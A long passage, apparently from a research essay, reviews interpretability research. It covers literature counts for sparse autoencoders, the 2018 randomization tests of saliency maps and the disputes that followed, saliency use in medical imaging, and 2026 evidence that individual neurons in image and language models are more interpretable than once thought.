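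The closest thing to a yearly count of sparse autoencoder (SAE) studies is a by-product of a literature review. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) selected 138 studies that apply SAEs to language models or related systems for their review, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. One dates from 2023, 18 from 2024, 53 from 2025 and 66 from 2026, up to 12 October. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against reading these figures as a growth curve. They dated each study by the version they cited, so a 2024 preprint published at a conference in 2025 counts towards 2025.

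Still, the 66 studies dated 2026 suggest that researchers in general did not abandon SAEs soon after Google DeepMind reported negative results in March 2025 and changed direction. Some of these projects must have taken a long time to reach publication, though, and a selected list can't show whether the rate of new work has slowed.

### How researchers tested their methods

Several counts measure what evidence researchers offered when they introduced a method, but none shows directly whether most people adopted the method before anyone compared it fairly with a baseline.

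Nauta and colleagues searched the titles of papers at twelve computer science conferences for words such as "explainable" and "interpretability". They found 606 papers and kept 361 after screening, and 312 of those introduced a method. A third of the 312 offered only anecdotal evidence, usually a few examples that looked convincing. Another 58% included some quantitative evaluation, and 22% tested the explanations on people. The share with only anecdotal evidence fell over the period, but the share with user studies stayed at about 20%. Nauta and colleagues list only five papers that used a randomization test on a network's weights.

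More recent papers include more comparisons. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 77% of the papers in their sample proposed a new method as the main contribution, 74% compared their work with existing interpretability methods, and 56% tested whether their explanations were faithful to the model's behaviour. Only 11% formally defined what they meant by interpretability or explainability, and only 11% ran a user study.

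The 74% is less reassuring than it looks because the question was about comparisons with other interpretability methods. A paper showing that a new SAE beats an older one would count, even if a simple probe beat both. The language model also recorded what the papers claimed without assessing the quality of their experiments.

Estimates of how common user testing is vary widely. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, started with 18,254 papers containing keywords related to explainability or interpretability. Of these, 253 also contained terms suggesting that people had taken part in an evaluation, and 128 of those included a human study. That is 0.7% of the original set, about a thirtieth of the figure from Nauta and colleagues. Much of the gap probably comes from how the papers were counted. Nauta and colleagues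 read papers that introduced explanation methods at selective conferences, while Suh and colleagues divided by a much broader set of papers. Their search would also miss a human study described in unexpected words.

All these percentages combine different methods. They show that weak testing was common before sparse autoencoders (SAEs) arrived, but not whether SAE researchers tested their methods less carefully than researchers who studied saliency maps or neurons.

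### Influence on language research

Citations give some idea of whether anyone outside interpretability uses its results. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) uses a network of 185,384 papers, made up of everything published from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, two large conferences on language processing, plus the papers these cited and the papers that cited them. Both conferences have had a section for "interpretability and analysis" since 2020. It grew from 90 papers that year to 160 in 2023, faster than any other section that existed throughout that period. The label covers studies of how language models behave as well as what happens inside them.

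A random interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57% chance of being cited more than a random machine translation paper from the same year. Most citations of interpretability papers came from papers on other subjects, according to software that guessed each citing paper's subject. But a paper can cite work that had little influence on it. Of the 50 most-cited papers on other subjects, 28 were not strongly influenced by any interpretability work, according to an automatic measure of each citation's importance to the citing paper.

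Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 people in language research between March and June 2024, of whom 61% did not work on interpretability. Of the 138, 133 considered interpretability work important. Most agreed that progress over the previous five years would have been slower without it, but few thought progress would have been impossible. When asked what was missing, a quarter of those who answered mentioned a unified understanding or big picture, and a tenth mentioned agreement on reliable methods.

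Respondents who worked on interpretability, read a lot of it or often used its concepts rated its contribution to progress lower than other respondents did. Mosbach and colleagues suggest this may be because insiders judge the average paper, while outsiders mostly see the best-known ones.

Information cascades depend on people having doubts that others can't see, and this survey found a difference of that kind between insiders and outsiders. But its questions were about interpretability as a whole, and a researcher could think the field had achieved little and still have good reasons for preferring SAEs to neurons. The respondents were also volunteers, and 41% were doctoral students.

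### Labels, missing work and reasons

Counts of mechanistic interpretability papers depend heavily on how the papers are identified. The percentages from Moshkovitz and colleagues imply about 61 such papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in 2024. Khanbayov and Kurban counted 27 that year at the same three conferences and two others. A language model that reads a paper can recognise mechanistic work that a search for the phrase in titles or keywords would miss. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka also found unrelated papers, because biologists and doctors write about mechanisms too. Most of their results from PubMed, a medical database, concerned mechanistic explanations in medicine.

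Counts can also rise because researchers relabel their work without changing what they do. Researchers used probes long before anyone spoke of mechanistic interpretability, but many now classify probing as a mechanistic method. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) quotes the person who introduced the term as wanting "to distinguish the work I was doing on circuits" from other research, notably saliency maps. Saliency maps had so put off colleagues at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI laboratories, that they dismissed interpretability altogether, and a new name might persuade them to look again. The label's better reputation may therefore explain some of its later growth.

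Conference counts also lag behind practice and leave out important work. Bricken and colleagues published their SAE results on a website for Anthropic's interpretability research, and Google DeepMind's team posted its negative results on an internet forum. Khanbayov and Kurban also excluded workshops, where new topics often appear first. A conference paper's date can mislead too. Cunningham and colleagues released their SAE paper in September 2023, but Lamsiyah and colleagues cite it as a 2024 paper.

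Even a perfect count would not separate herding from justified convergence, because it would leave out researchers' reasons for choosing a method. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked about those reasons in a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners who had recently used methods for explaining trained models. Twenty-four had used feature attribution, the older approach, and only four had used mechanistic interpretability. Respondents could give several reasons. Eighteen said the method was easy to implement or well documented, 16 said it was popular, and 10 said it had rigorous research and testing behind it.

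We would expect people who were herding to give popularity as a reason, but it can also be a sensible reason if the popular method has better code and support. The prominence of ease and documentation fits Fujimura's account of bandwagons. But the sample is small, and people who apply these methods may choose them differently from people who invent them.

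## Randomization experiments on saliency maps, and what followed

In 2018, researchers published tests with damaging results for saliency maps. Practice in the eight years since shows how the maps' designers and users each responded.

### Why the maps spread

Saliency maps are easy to make and inspect. The gradient version takes one backward pass, and anyone can see whether the bright pixels lie on a dog or on the grass behind it. Grad-CAM, a variant that later became standard in medicine, works on many image networks without retraining or changes to their design. *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence on Medical Images* (2023) lists this among its great advantages. The review *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* attributes Grad-CAM's frequent use to how easily people can visualize the results.

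By 2018 there were many variants of the saliency map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) observed that visual appeal had often guided the design of these variants. The table lists the main ones they tested. S is the network's score for a class, x is the image and x̄ is a blank reference image.

| Method | How it computes the map | Result in the 2018 tests |
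|---|---|---|
| Gradient | ∂S/∂x | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | Adds up the activation grids of the last convolutional layer, weighted by their average gradients, and keeps the positive part | Passed |
| Guided backpropagation | The gradient, with negative values set to zero at each ReLU on the way back | Failed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | Failed |
| Gradient × input | x multiplied by ∂S/∂x, pixel by pixel | Mixed |
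| Integrated gradients | (x − x̄) multiplied by the average gradient between x̄ and x | Mixed |

A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position in an image, so each filter produces a grid of activations that shows where it responds. Grad-CAM maps are coarse because they use the grids from the last convolutional layer, which are small. Guided backpropagation produces much sharper maps.

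### The 2018 tests

If a saliency map explains what a network has learned, destroying what the network has learned should change the map. Adebayo and colleagues, most of them at Google Brain, tested this in two ways.

For the weight test, the researchers computed a map for a trained network. They then replaced the weights nearest the output with random numbers, computed the map again, and repeated this, moving towards the input, until no learned weights remained. They also randomized single layers while keeping the others intact. Their largest network was Inception v3, trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, which they randomized in 17 stages. They also used a small convolutional network and a plain fully connected one, and trained each on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST).

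For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labeled 7, and trained a network until it got more than 95% of these labels right. Such a network has memorized its training images and can only guess on new ones. If its saliency maps look like those of a properly trained network, the method can't be explaining how images relate to labels. As an example, they described someone who assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random and gets the same explanations as before.

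They measured the similarity of two maps in several ways. A rank correlation, which they calculated both with and without the signs of the values, compares the order in which the maps rank the pixels. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch. A third measure compares the directions of the edges in the two maps.

Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM maps barely changed in the weight test, no matter how much of the network was randomized. In the label test, guided backpropagation still marked most of a digit as positive evidence, even though the network had only memorized random labels.

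Gradient × input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. In one photograph, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomization, but the signs of the values became random almost at once, which a picture of absolute values would not show. The outline remained because both methods multiply by the input. In an MNIST image, for example, most pixels are black, with the value 0, so the product is 0 there whatever the gradient is, and even a random gradient produces a picture of the digit.

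Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, an old image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses neither a network nor training data. Its pictures looked strikingly like some saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants. A very simple network shows how this can happen. It slides a 3 × 3 filter w over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at pixel (i, j) is then

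Σ a(i+k, j+l) · w(k, l), with k and l running from −1 to 1

where a is 1 at positions where the ReLU passes a positive number and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform patch of sky, all the nearby values of a are the same, so neighbouring pixels get the same gradient. At an edge, some are 1 and some are 0, and the gradient changes. Edges therefore appear in the map even if the filter is random.

Guided backpropagation dates from 2014, so people had used it for about four years before this comparison with a baseline that takes very little work to produce. That is one of the signs of herding, although there had been some tests and warnings. Samek and colleagues had proposed measuring how much altering the highlighted pixels lowers a network's score. In 2016 Mahendran and Vedaldi (a co-author of the original saliency paper) had shown that some of these methods hardly distinguish one neuron from another.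 Earlier in 2018, Nie and colleagues had shown that guided backpropagation can amount to a partial reconstruction of the input. Adebayo and colleagues cited all this work, and described their own paper as a step towards better evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

### Replies and refinements

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) objected that the choice of images could make a good method fail the randomization test. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map for a trained network should highlight the digit, and a map for a random network may highlight it too. In causal inference terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researcher tests it on.

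They therefore designed tasks where the correct map would differ from an untrained network's. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell cut digits from whole ones. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digit images, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition. They also combined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, with a label that depended on only one of them. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that mattered, and its maps looked clearly different from those of a random network. The plain gradient did equally well, so Yona and Greenfeld saw no reason in these tests to prefer it to guided backpropagation.

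This shows that guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned. But the evidence is a set of example images that the two researchers judged by eye, and it doesn't help someone who has an ordinary photograph of a single centred object. If a random network would give nearly the same map, that person can learn little about the trained network from the map, whatever the reason for the similarity.

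An earlier study of chest X-rays produced a result that fits their argument. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), Arun, Gaw and colleagues, including Adebayo, ran the weight test on eight methods. A method passed if randomizing the whole network changed its maps at least as much as switching to a different X-ray would. Guided backpropagation passed, although it had failed on photographs with a network of the same design. The difference may be due to the images or to the pass criterion, which Adebayo and colleagues had not used in 2018.

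Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found problems with the randomization procedure. In 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they blurred the 30 highest-ranked regions in each map and measured how far the network's score fell. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than the plain gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, although it had ranked below them in the weight test. Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that Binder and four of his co-authors had helped to invent, also did substantially better than those three.

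Noise is part of the explanation. When SSIM compares a patch of map A with the same patch of map B, it multiplies two factors, one of which is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_AB is the covariance of the patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a constant that is normally small. The value is 1 for identical patches and close to 0 for patches of unrelated noise, which have almost no covariance. In the weight test, a value close to 0 counts as an excellent result, so a method that ignored the network and drew random dots would pass easily. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are noisy, which may explain some of their success in 2018.

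Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map shouldn't change completely, because randomizing from the output downwards leaves the lower layers unchanged until late in the test. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, random layers above them can't respond to it either, so the lake should stay dark in the map. Large activations also tend to remain influential. If every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in another group of the same size, then by their formula random weights would give the small activations a larger positive total than the large ones at most about 3% of the time. They also randomized one layer in ResNets, which have connections that skip over layers, and found that the class scores still correlated with the original scores.

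None of this contradicts the requirement that a map should respond to what the network has learned. Binder and colleagues recommend using the weight test only to decide whether a method passes, not to rank the methods that do. They also recount an earlier reply from Sundararajan and Taly, who showed that integrated gradients pass when one keeps the signs of the attributions. The blurring test also has a weakness, since a partly blurred photograph may be unlike anything the network saw in training. Hedström and colleagues have since devised a weight test that needs less computation, which *REPEAT* (2024) uses. The test randomizes the whole network at once and checks whether the maps become more complex, as one would expect if they turned into noise.

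Language researchers had a similar dispute over attention weights, the numbers that set how much each word contributes to a later step of a language model's calculation. Many people treated these weights as an explanation of the model's output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that the weights often didn't correlate with gradient-based measures of importance, and that very different weights could give the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the answer depends on what counts as an explanation. They proposed four tests, including a comparison with equal weights for every word and a measure of how much the weights vary between training runs. Where they could find alternative weights that gave the same predictions, those weights did badly on one of the tests, so they concluded that the earlier work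 had not shown attention to be useless as an explanation. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recommended using saliency methods instead, two years after some of them had failed the randomization tests. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) still described the debate as unlikely to end soon.

### What designers of new methods did

Some researchers began running the tests on their own methods. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020), an early example, reports both tests and a third that deletes the highlighted pixels and retrains the classifier. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the 2018 procedure to a newer type of image network. Researchers later applied the same kind of test to sparse autoencoders.

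The quality of these checks varies. *SUNY* (2023) illustrates its pass with maps for one example image, which is close to the visual judgement that the tests were meant to replace. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a bad result for one of its new methods. Randomizing the last three layers of a network left the rank correlation between the original and new maps at about 1.00. The paper cites known flaws in the test and treats it as one diagnostic among several. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM and cites Binder and colleagues, so the refinements to the tests have also affected practice.

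The tests also appear in guidance on assessing and reporting AI methods. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, asks developers to document a check that an explanation method gives insight into the model. It gives the label test as an example and warns that a method that fails may be little more than an edge detector. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which includes a reporting checklist, calls both tests necessary but not sufficient.

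Researchers in several applied fields have also run the weight test. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) reports good results for integrated gradients and gradient × input on a weather model. In *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease, randomizing the final classifier was enough to lower the correlation between Grad-CAM's map and the original to 0.39. The correlation for SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image, was still 0.75 at that stage and fell below 0.35 only after the researchers randomized earlier layers. In *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that read heart traces, even plain gradient maps kept some correlation after complete randomization, although gradients had passed the test in 2018. These differences support Yona and Greenfeld's view that a result on one task may not carry over to another.

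*Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* gives a clear example of what the test can catch. Randomizing only the last block of the network changed the predicted class for between a third and two thirds of the images. The maps from a method called LeGrad hardly changed, with correlations above 0.93, so they couldn't be explaining those predictions. Another method passed, but the researchers called this "a weak guarantee" because no vet had checked whether its maps fell on actual lesions.

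It is unclear how common such testing has become. Examples like these are easy to find precisely because they mention the test.

### What users did

Doctors and medical researchers had good reason to be careful with saliency maps even before the later refinements. Arun and colleagues scored saliency maps from 0 to 1 against areas of disease that experts had marked on chest X-rays. They also scored a single map, used for every patient, that averaged all the marked areas in their training and validation data.

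| | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Same average map for every patient | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Best saliency method | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Only one of the eight methods clearly beat the fixed map, and that method failed the weight test on both datasets. A low score means that a doctor shouldn't use the map to find the disease, which is how clinical researchers were using such maps. The map may still correctly show what the network relies on, since that may lie outside the diseased area.

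Researchers kept using saliency maps in medical imaging anyway. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 studies published from 2022 to 2026. Grad-CAM accounted for 36 of the 76 uses of an explanation method. None of the studies tested whether the explanations were faithful to the network, and 27 evaluated them only by describing how they looked. One study measured whether clinicians trusted them.

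Other reviews found a similar pattern. In *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, 163 of the 305 studies that explained a finished model used visual methods such as Grad-CAM, saliency maps and attention maps. In *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer*, 31 of the 127 studies used Grad-CAM and three used other saliency maps. The pattern isn't universal. Of the 14 studies in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, six used networks designed to be interpretable and five added visual explanations afterwards. In *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, only 40 of 213 studies used any explanation method.

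Guided backpropagation, the best-known failure of 2018, also kept some users. Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2026), in *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, reviewed about 409 brain-imaging studies from 2017 to 2025 and named it among the predominant methods. Citing Binder and colleagues, they warned readers not to rely on weight tests, and they called the evidence on guided backpropagation contradictory. The method also did poorly on a benchmark they mentioned, in which researchers added artificial lesions to brain scans so that they knew what a correct map would show.

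Guided backpropagation may have stayed in use partly because experts liked its pictures. Arun and colleagues cite a study in which ophthalmologists and optometrists rated it highly. The sharp outlines that made its output resemble an edge detector's may also have made it convincing to people who know what an eye should look like.

### Critique, standards or a change of systems

The 2018 critique doesn't seem to have ended the wave of saliency maps. The number of attribution papers at the main machine learning conferences was still rising in 2024–25, and medical researchers were still publishing Grad-CAM maps in 2026. The best evidence that the critique did end the wave concerns a small group at Google Brain who, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe's history, had given up on interpretability because of saliency maps. Adebayo and colleagues did much of their work in the same laboratory, so their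 results may have contributed. But the history doesn't separate the effect of their tests from a more general disappointment with the maps.

The evidence better supports the view that the critique changed how researchers evaluate saliency methods without much reducing their use. Designers of new methods run the tests, argue about the details and sometimes report failures, but none of the 61 dental studies tested faithfulness. Grad-CAM's dominance is weak evidence that users learned from the critique, even though it passed the tests in 2018 and Al-Hammad and colleagues list no study that used guided backpropagation. The reviews attribute its popularity to convenience, and people choosing methods for their faithfulness would probably have checked it at least occasionally, so Grad-CAM might have become dominant without the tests.

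A change in the systems researchers study explains more of the shift in machine learning itself. In the 2025 conference papers, attribution was more common in vision research, and mechanistic work was more common in language research. Medical imaging is consistent with this, since its researchers still mostly work with image networks and mostly use saliency maps. But these comparisons are between fields, and vision and language researchers differ in other ways. Better evidence would come from following individual researchers as they moved from images to text and recording when they dropped saliency maps.

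The shift from image networks to language models can't be the whole explanation either. Saliency methods work on text, and some language researchers were recommending them in 2020. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues were still working on image networks when they set out their programme that year. They had moved on to a different question, how a network computes its answer, before language models became the main thing to explain.

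The continued use of saliency maps after a well-publicized negative result fits Fujimura's account of convenient tools better than it fits formal models of herding as a rational information cascade. Grad-CAM is a poor test of this, because the 2018 results gave its users no reason to stop using it. Guided backpropagation in brain imaging is a better test, but Rahman and colleagues' overall ranking combines studies from before and after the 2018 results. A count by year would show whether brain researchers kept choosing the method after 2018 or whether it ranks among the leading methods partly because of earlier studies.

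## Neurons: the evidence for dropping them, re-examined in 2026

Many researchers kept using saliency maps after a damaging test, but many stopped studying neurons because of evidence that now looks weaker, at least for image networks. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped produce much of that evidence, wrote that he and his colleagues had misread it.

### How researchers came to study neurons

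Each layer of a network takes the previous layer's activations as input, so a single neuron's activation might be a meaningful variable for later layers. In *Neuron Interpretation*, Feucht and Bau (2024) say this reasoning motivated an early line of interpretability work.

Early results on neurons were encouraging. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) lists studies from 2012 to 2021 that found neurons closely aligned with recognisable concepts. In 2017, for example, Radford and colleagues trained a language model on product reviews and found a unit that tracked whether a review was favourable. In 2021, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues described neurons that responded to the same person or character in photographs, drawings and written text.

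*Zoom In*, the 2020 paper by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, went further by studying the weights between neurons. In the image network InceptionV1, they found a car detector that takes its inputs from detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels. If most of the network worked like this, researchers could hope to understand it by following the connections between neurons. But the paper also described neurons that didn't fit this pattern.

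### Why many gave up on them

The best-known misfit was neuron 4e:55, which responded to both cat faces and car fronts. Another was a circuit that Olah and Cammarata found in 2019, in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature in the dog neurons, where later neurons could read it back out. They introduced superposition with this example, which was the only such circuit they showed. Cammarata writes that it was the only one he ever saw. The last layer of InceptionV1 looked worse still, because they could easily interpret almost none of its neurons.

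In 2021 Bolukbasi and colleagues found that explanations of neurons in language models change with the dataset. If a neuron seems to detect place names in one collection of texts and dates in another, neither explanation can be complete. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, count this among the observations that turned researchers away from neurons. They also mention signs that the representation of a concept changes from layer to layer, and that models spread their recall of a fact over many neurons.

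In 2023 two laboratories measured how interpretable neurons were. At OpenAI, a project that Cammarata had started used GPT-4 to write explanations of neurons in the much smaller GPT-2, then checked how well each explanation predicted the neuron's activations. By the team's most generous measure, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable. At Anthropic, Bricken and colleagues rated the neurons of their one-layer language model on a rubric from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

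Both scores depend on the explainer as well as the neuron. GPT-4 mostly summarised examples of what had activated a neuron and couldn't run experiments. The scores were a good reason to doubt that anyone could interpret neurons with the tools of 2023, but weaker evidence that the neurons had no interpretable role.

They were also weak evidence for superposition in particular. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other ways that a neuron can come to respond to unrelated things. One is that the network stores its concepts along directions that don't overlap but don't line up with the neurons either. Suppose two neurons hold two concepts like this:

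n₁ = x₁ + x₂

n₂ = x₁ − x₂

Both neurons respond to both concepts, even though the network has as many neurons as concepts. Half the sum of n₁ and n₂ is exactly x₁. A researcher who found such neurons would be right to look for directions instead, but she would need a dictionary with only two entries. Researchers built sparse autoencoders with many times more features than neurons because they expected superposition.

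### A fairer comparison

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), first released in November 2025, provides the most controlled evidence that researchers had underrated neurons. The team, mostly from the research laboratory Transluce, compared neurons with SAE features as the parts of a circuit. They tested both in the language model Llama 3.1 8B on a standard grammar task, in which the model should continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". In harder versions, another noun comes between the subject and the verb.

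For each type of sentence, the researchers ranked the model's units by their effect on the answer, using 300 pairs of sentences, and tested the top-ranked units on 40 new pairs. In the test they left the chosen units running and fixed all the others at their average activations. With s for how strongly the model prefers the right verb form to the wrong one, they calculated

faithfulness = (s(circuit) − s(nothing)) / (s(whole model) − s(nothing))

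A circuit that does the whole task scores 1. The reverse test held the chosen units fixed to check that the rest of the model could no longer do the task.

In earlier comparisons SAE features had given much smaller circuits than neurons. Arora and colleagues traced the gap to two technical choices. One was which numbers to compare with the SAE features. The neurons of a transformer sit in its MLP blocks, and each block first computes a list of neuron activations h and then multiplies it by a matrix of weights to get its output:

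y = Wh

Earlier studies used the entries of y as their baseline, but each entry is a weighted sum of all the neurons in the block. The network applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which makes training more likely to align concepts with individual neurons. It does not do this to the entries of y. When Arora and colleagues used the neuron activations, h, instead, the circuits were about 100 times smaller.

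The other choice was how to rank the units. Most circuit researchers used integrated gradients, a method from the saliency literature that is noisy in deep networks. Arora and colleagues replaced it with RelP, which borrows a rule from layer-wise relevance propagation, another saliency method. This closed the remaining gap, and about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores. Further tests on two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusion.

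The model and the task stayed the same throughout, so the improvement must have come from the tools. The tasks were narrow, though. Besides grammar, Arora and colleagues studied questions about state capitals. For those questions, they found small sets of neurons for steps such as getting from a city to its state, and altering these neurons changed the model's answer. Even when a circuit is small, researchers may not be able to tell what each neuron in it does.

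The comparison shows one sign of herding. The activations h needed no training and were available to anyone running the model, but nobody used them as the baseline in this kind of test until two years after the first SAE papers on language models. This criticism is limited to studies of circuits, since Bricken and colleagues had rated real neurons alongside their features.

### The image examples again

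Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability startup Goodfire, published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in mid-October 2026. DeepTech's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, describes his new reading of 4e:55, in which the neuron responds to a sharp, outward-opening V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. Fox faces and some rising flames and jets of water also excite it, while soft, round shapes suppress it. Older visualization methods sometimes added textures that a neuron doesn't detect, which had made other neurons look stranger than they were.

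Cammarata also returned to the circuit with the car and the dogs. If the network had stored the car across the dog neurons, some later neuron should read their combination and recover the car, but he writes that nothing does. He knows of no circuit published since then in which a later neuron recovers a feature this way.

New readings of two old examples are weak evidence, since a determined person can find something in common between almost any two things. The training experiments are more informative. Cammarata compared InceptionV1 with ConvNeXt, a more modern network, using the same training data and about the same number of weights. He could easily interpret 99–100% of the neurons in ConvNeXt's last layer. When he trained versions that differed 300-fold in size, the smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one car neuron for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that mixed unrelated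 things.

In another experiment he cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. Neurons for continuous curves in general or for closed rings replaced neurons that had each detected curves at a particular angle. The superposition hypothesis would suggest neurons that mix unrelated concepts instead. But curves are already alike, so even an arbitrary merger of curve detectors might look sensible. The comparison of different sizes is better evidence because it includes neurons for whole objects.

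Researchers had good reason to find the old networks confusing. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with its original design, the deep layers came out messy again, although he thinks their neurons had spread to related features. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* gives independent evidence from another old network, AlexNet. Principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, did better than single neurons on its two measures of completeness and in its user study.

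### Neurons in current language models

A neuron in most current language models is a little more complicated than the ones in older networks. It computes

h = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

where x is the input to the block, g and u are the neuron's own weights, and SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU. The SiLU part acts as a gate. When it is nearly closed, h is close to zero, and when it is open, h can be positive or negative. The neuron then adds h × w to the residual stream, the running total that each layer of the model reads and adds to. Here w is a fixed vector, the neuron's own column of W. Since one neuron can add w or subtract it, Cammarata counts the two signs as separate "poles".

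In a preliminary audit of the model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues don't yet understand 2–4%. These figures depend on how weak an activation has to be before it is ignored. For example, one neuron's strongest activations concern the *Titanic*, but its weak ones include other voyages and steam engines. In smaller sets he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations. Cammarata doesn't put much weight on any single score, and says he kept one because early reviewers "felt unanchored without even a rough number".

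He attributes most of the remaining oddities to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron grows offshoots during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This is plausible, but a chain of associations can link almost any two phrases, so an explanation of this kind needs to predict something. DeepTech describes a test of such predictions on 200 randomly chosen neurons. AI agents used the explanations to write new text that should activate each neuron, and similar text that shouldn't. Among the explanations that the team could evaluate, 76% of the text meant to activate a neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of the similar text. If both kinds of text are equally common, the accuracy is about 82%.

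Tigges and colleagues, whose team includes Cammarata, published more systematic tests in November 2026. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of its many blocks of neurons. When they kept only the 320 strongest activations among the 4,096 neurons in the chosen blocks and set the rest to zero, the model's loss, which measures how bad its predictions are, rose by 2.9%. If weak activations matter this little, researchers can reasonably concentrate on strong ones, which are easier to explain.

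To find out what a neuron does, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one whose effect greatly outweighed the others. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Their agents also wrote a description of each neuron, which a separate model used to tell passages that activate the neuron from random ones with 95% accuracy. This test is easier than it may seem, because random passages are seldom close to the neuron's subject. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description, token by token. This undid 73% of the damage that any replacement could have undone. The descriptions could also be used to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in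 a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, looked mainly at what a neuron adds to the model's output. They read the added vectors with the Jacobian lens, a tool for turning a model's internal states into words. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B contributes "John" both in a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who saw only the two questions would call this neuron polysemantic. In about 1% or less of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

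They also answered the other two objections to neurons. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually did require changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) then tested neurons on practical tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models.

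### What changed between 2023 and 2026

| Study | Model | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 | GPT-4's explanation predicts the neuron's activations | 1.7% of neurons |
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | One-layer language model | Rating on a rubric with a maximum of 14 | Median of 0 |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | One main job | About 90% of poles |
| Shone and Dunlap, 2026 | Open-weight language models | Neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once | About 1% of sampled cases or fewer |

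The models, tools and criteria all changed between the earlier and later rows, so the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a measure of progress. Better tools certainly contributed to it. In 2023 GPT-4 summarised a list of examples, while current agents form a hypothesis, inspect a neuron's connections, write new test sentences and look for counterexamples. Newer model designs probably contributed too, judging by the image networks.

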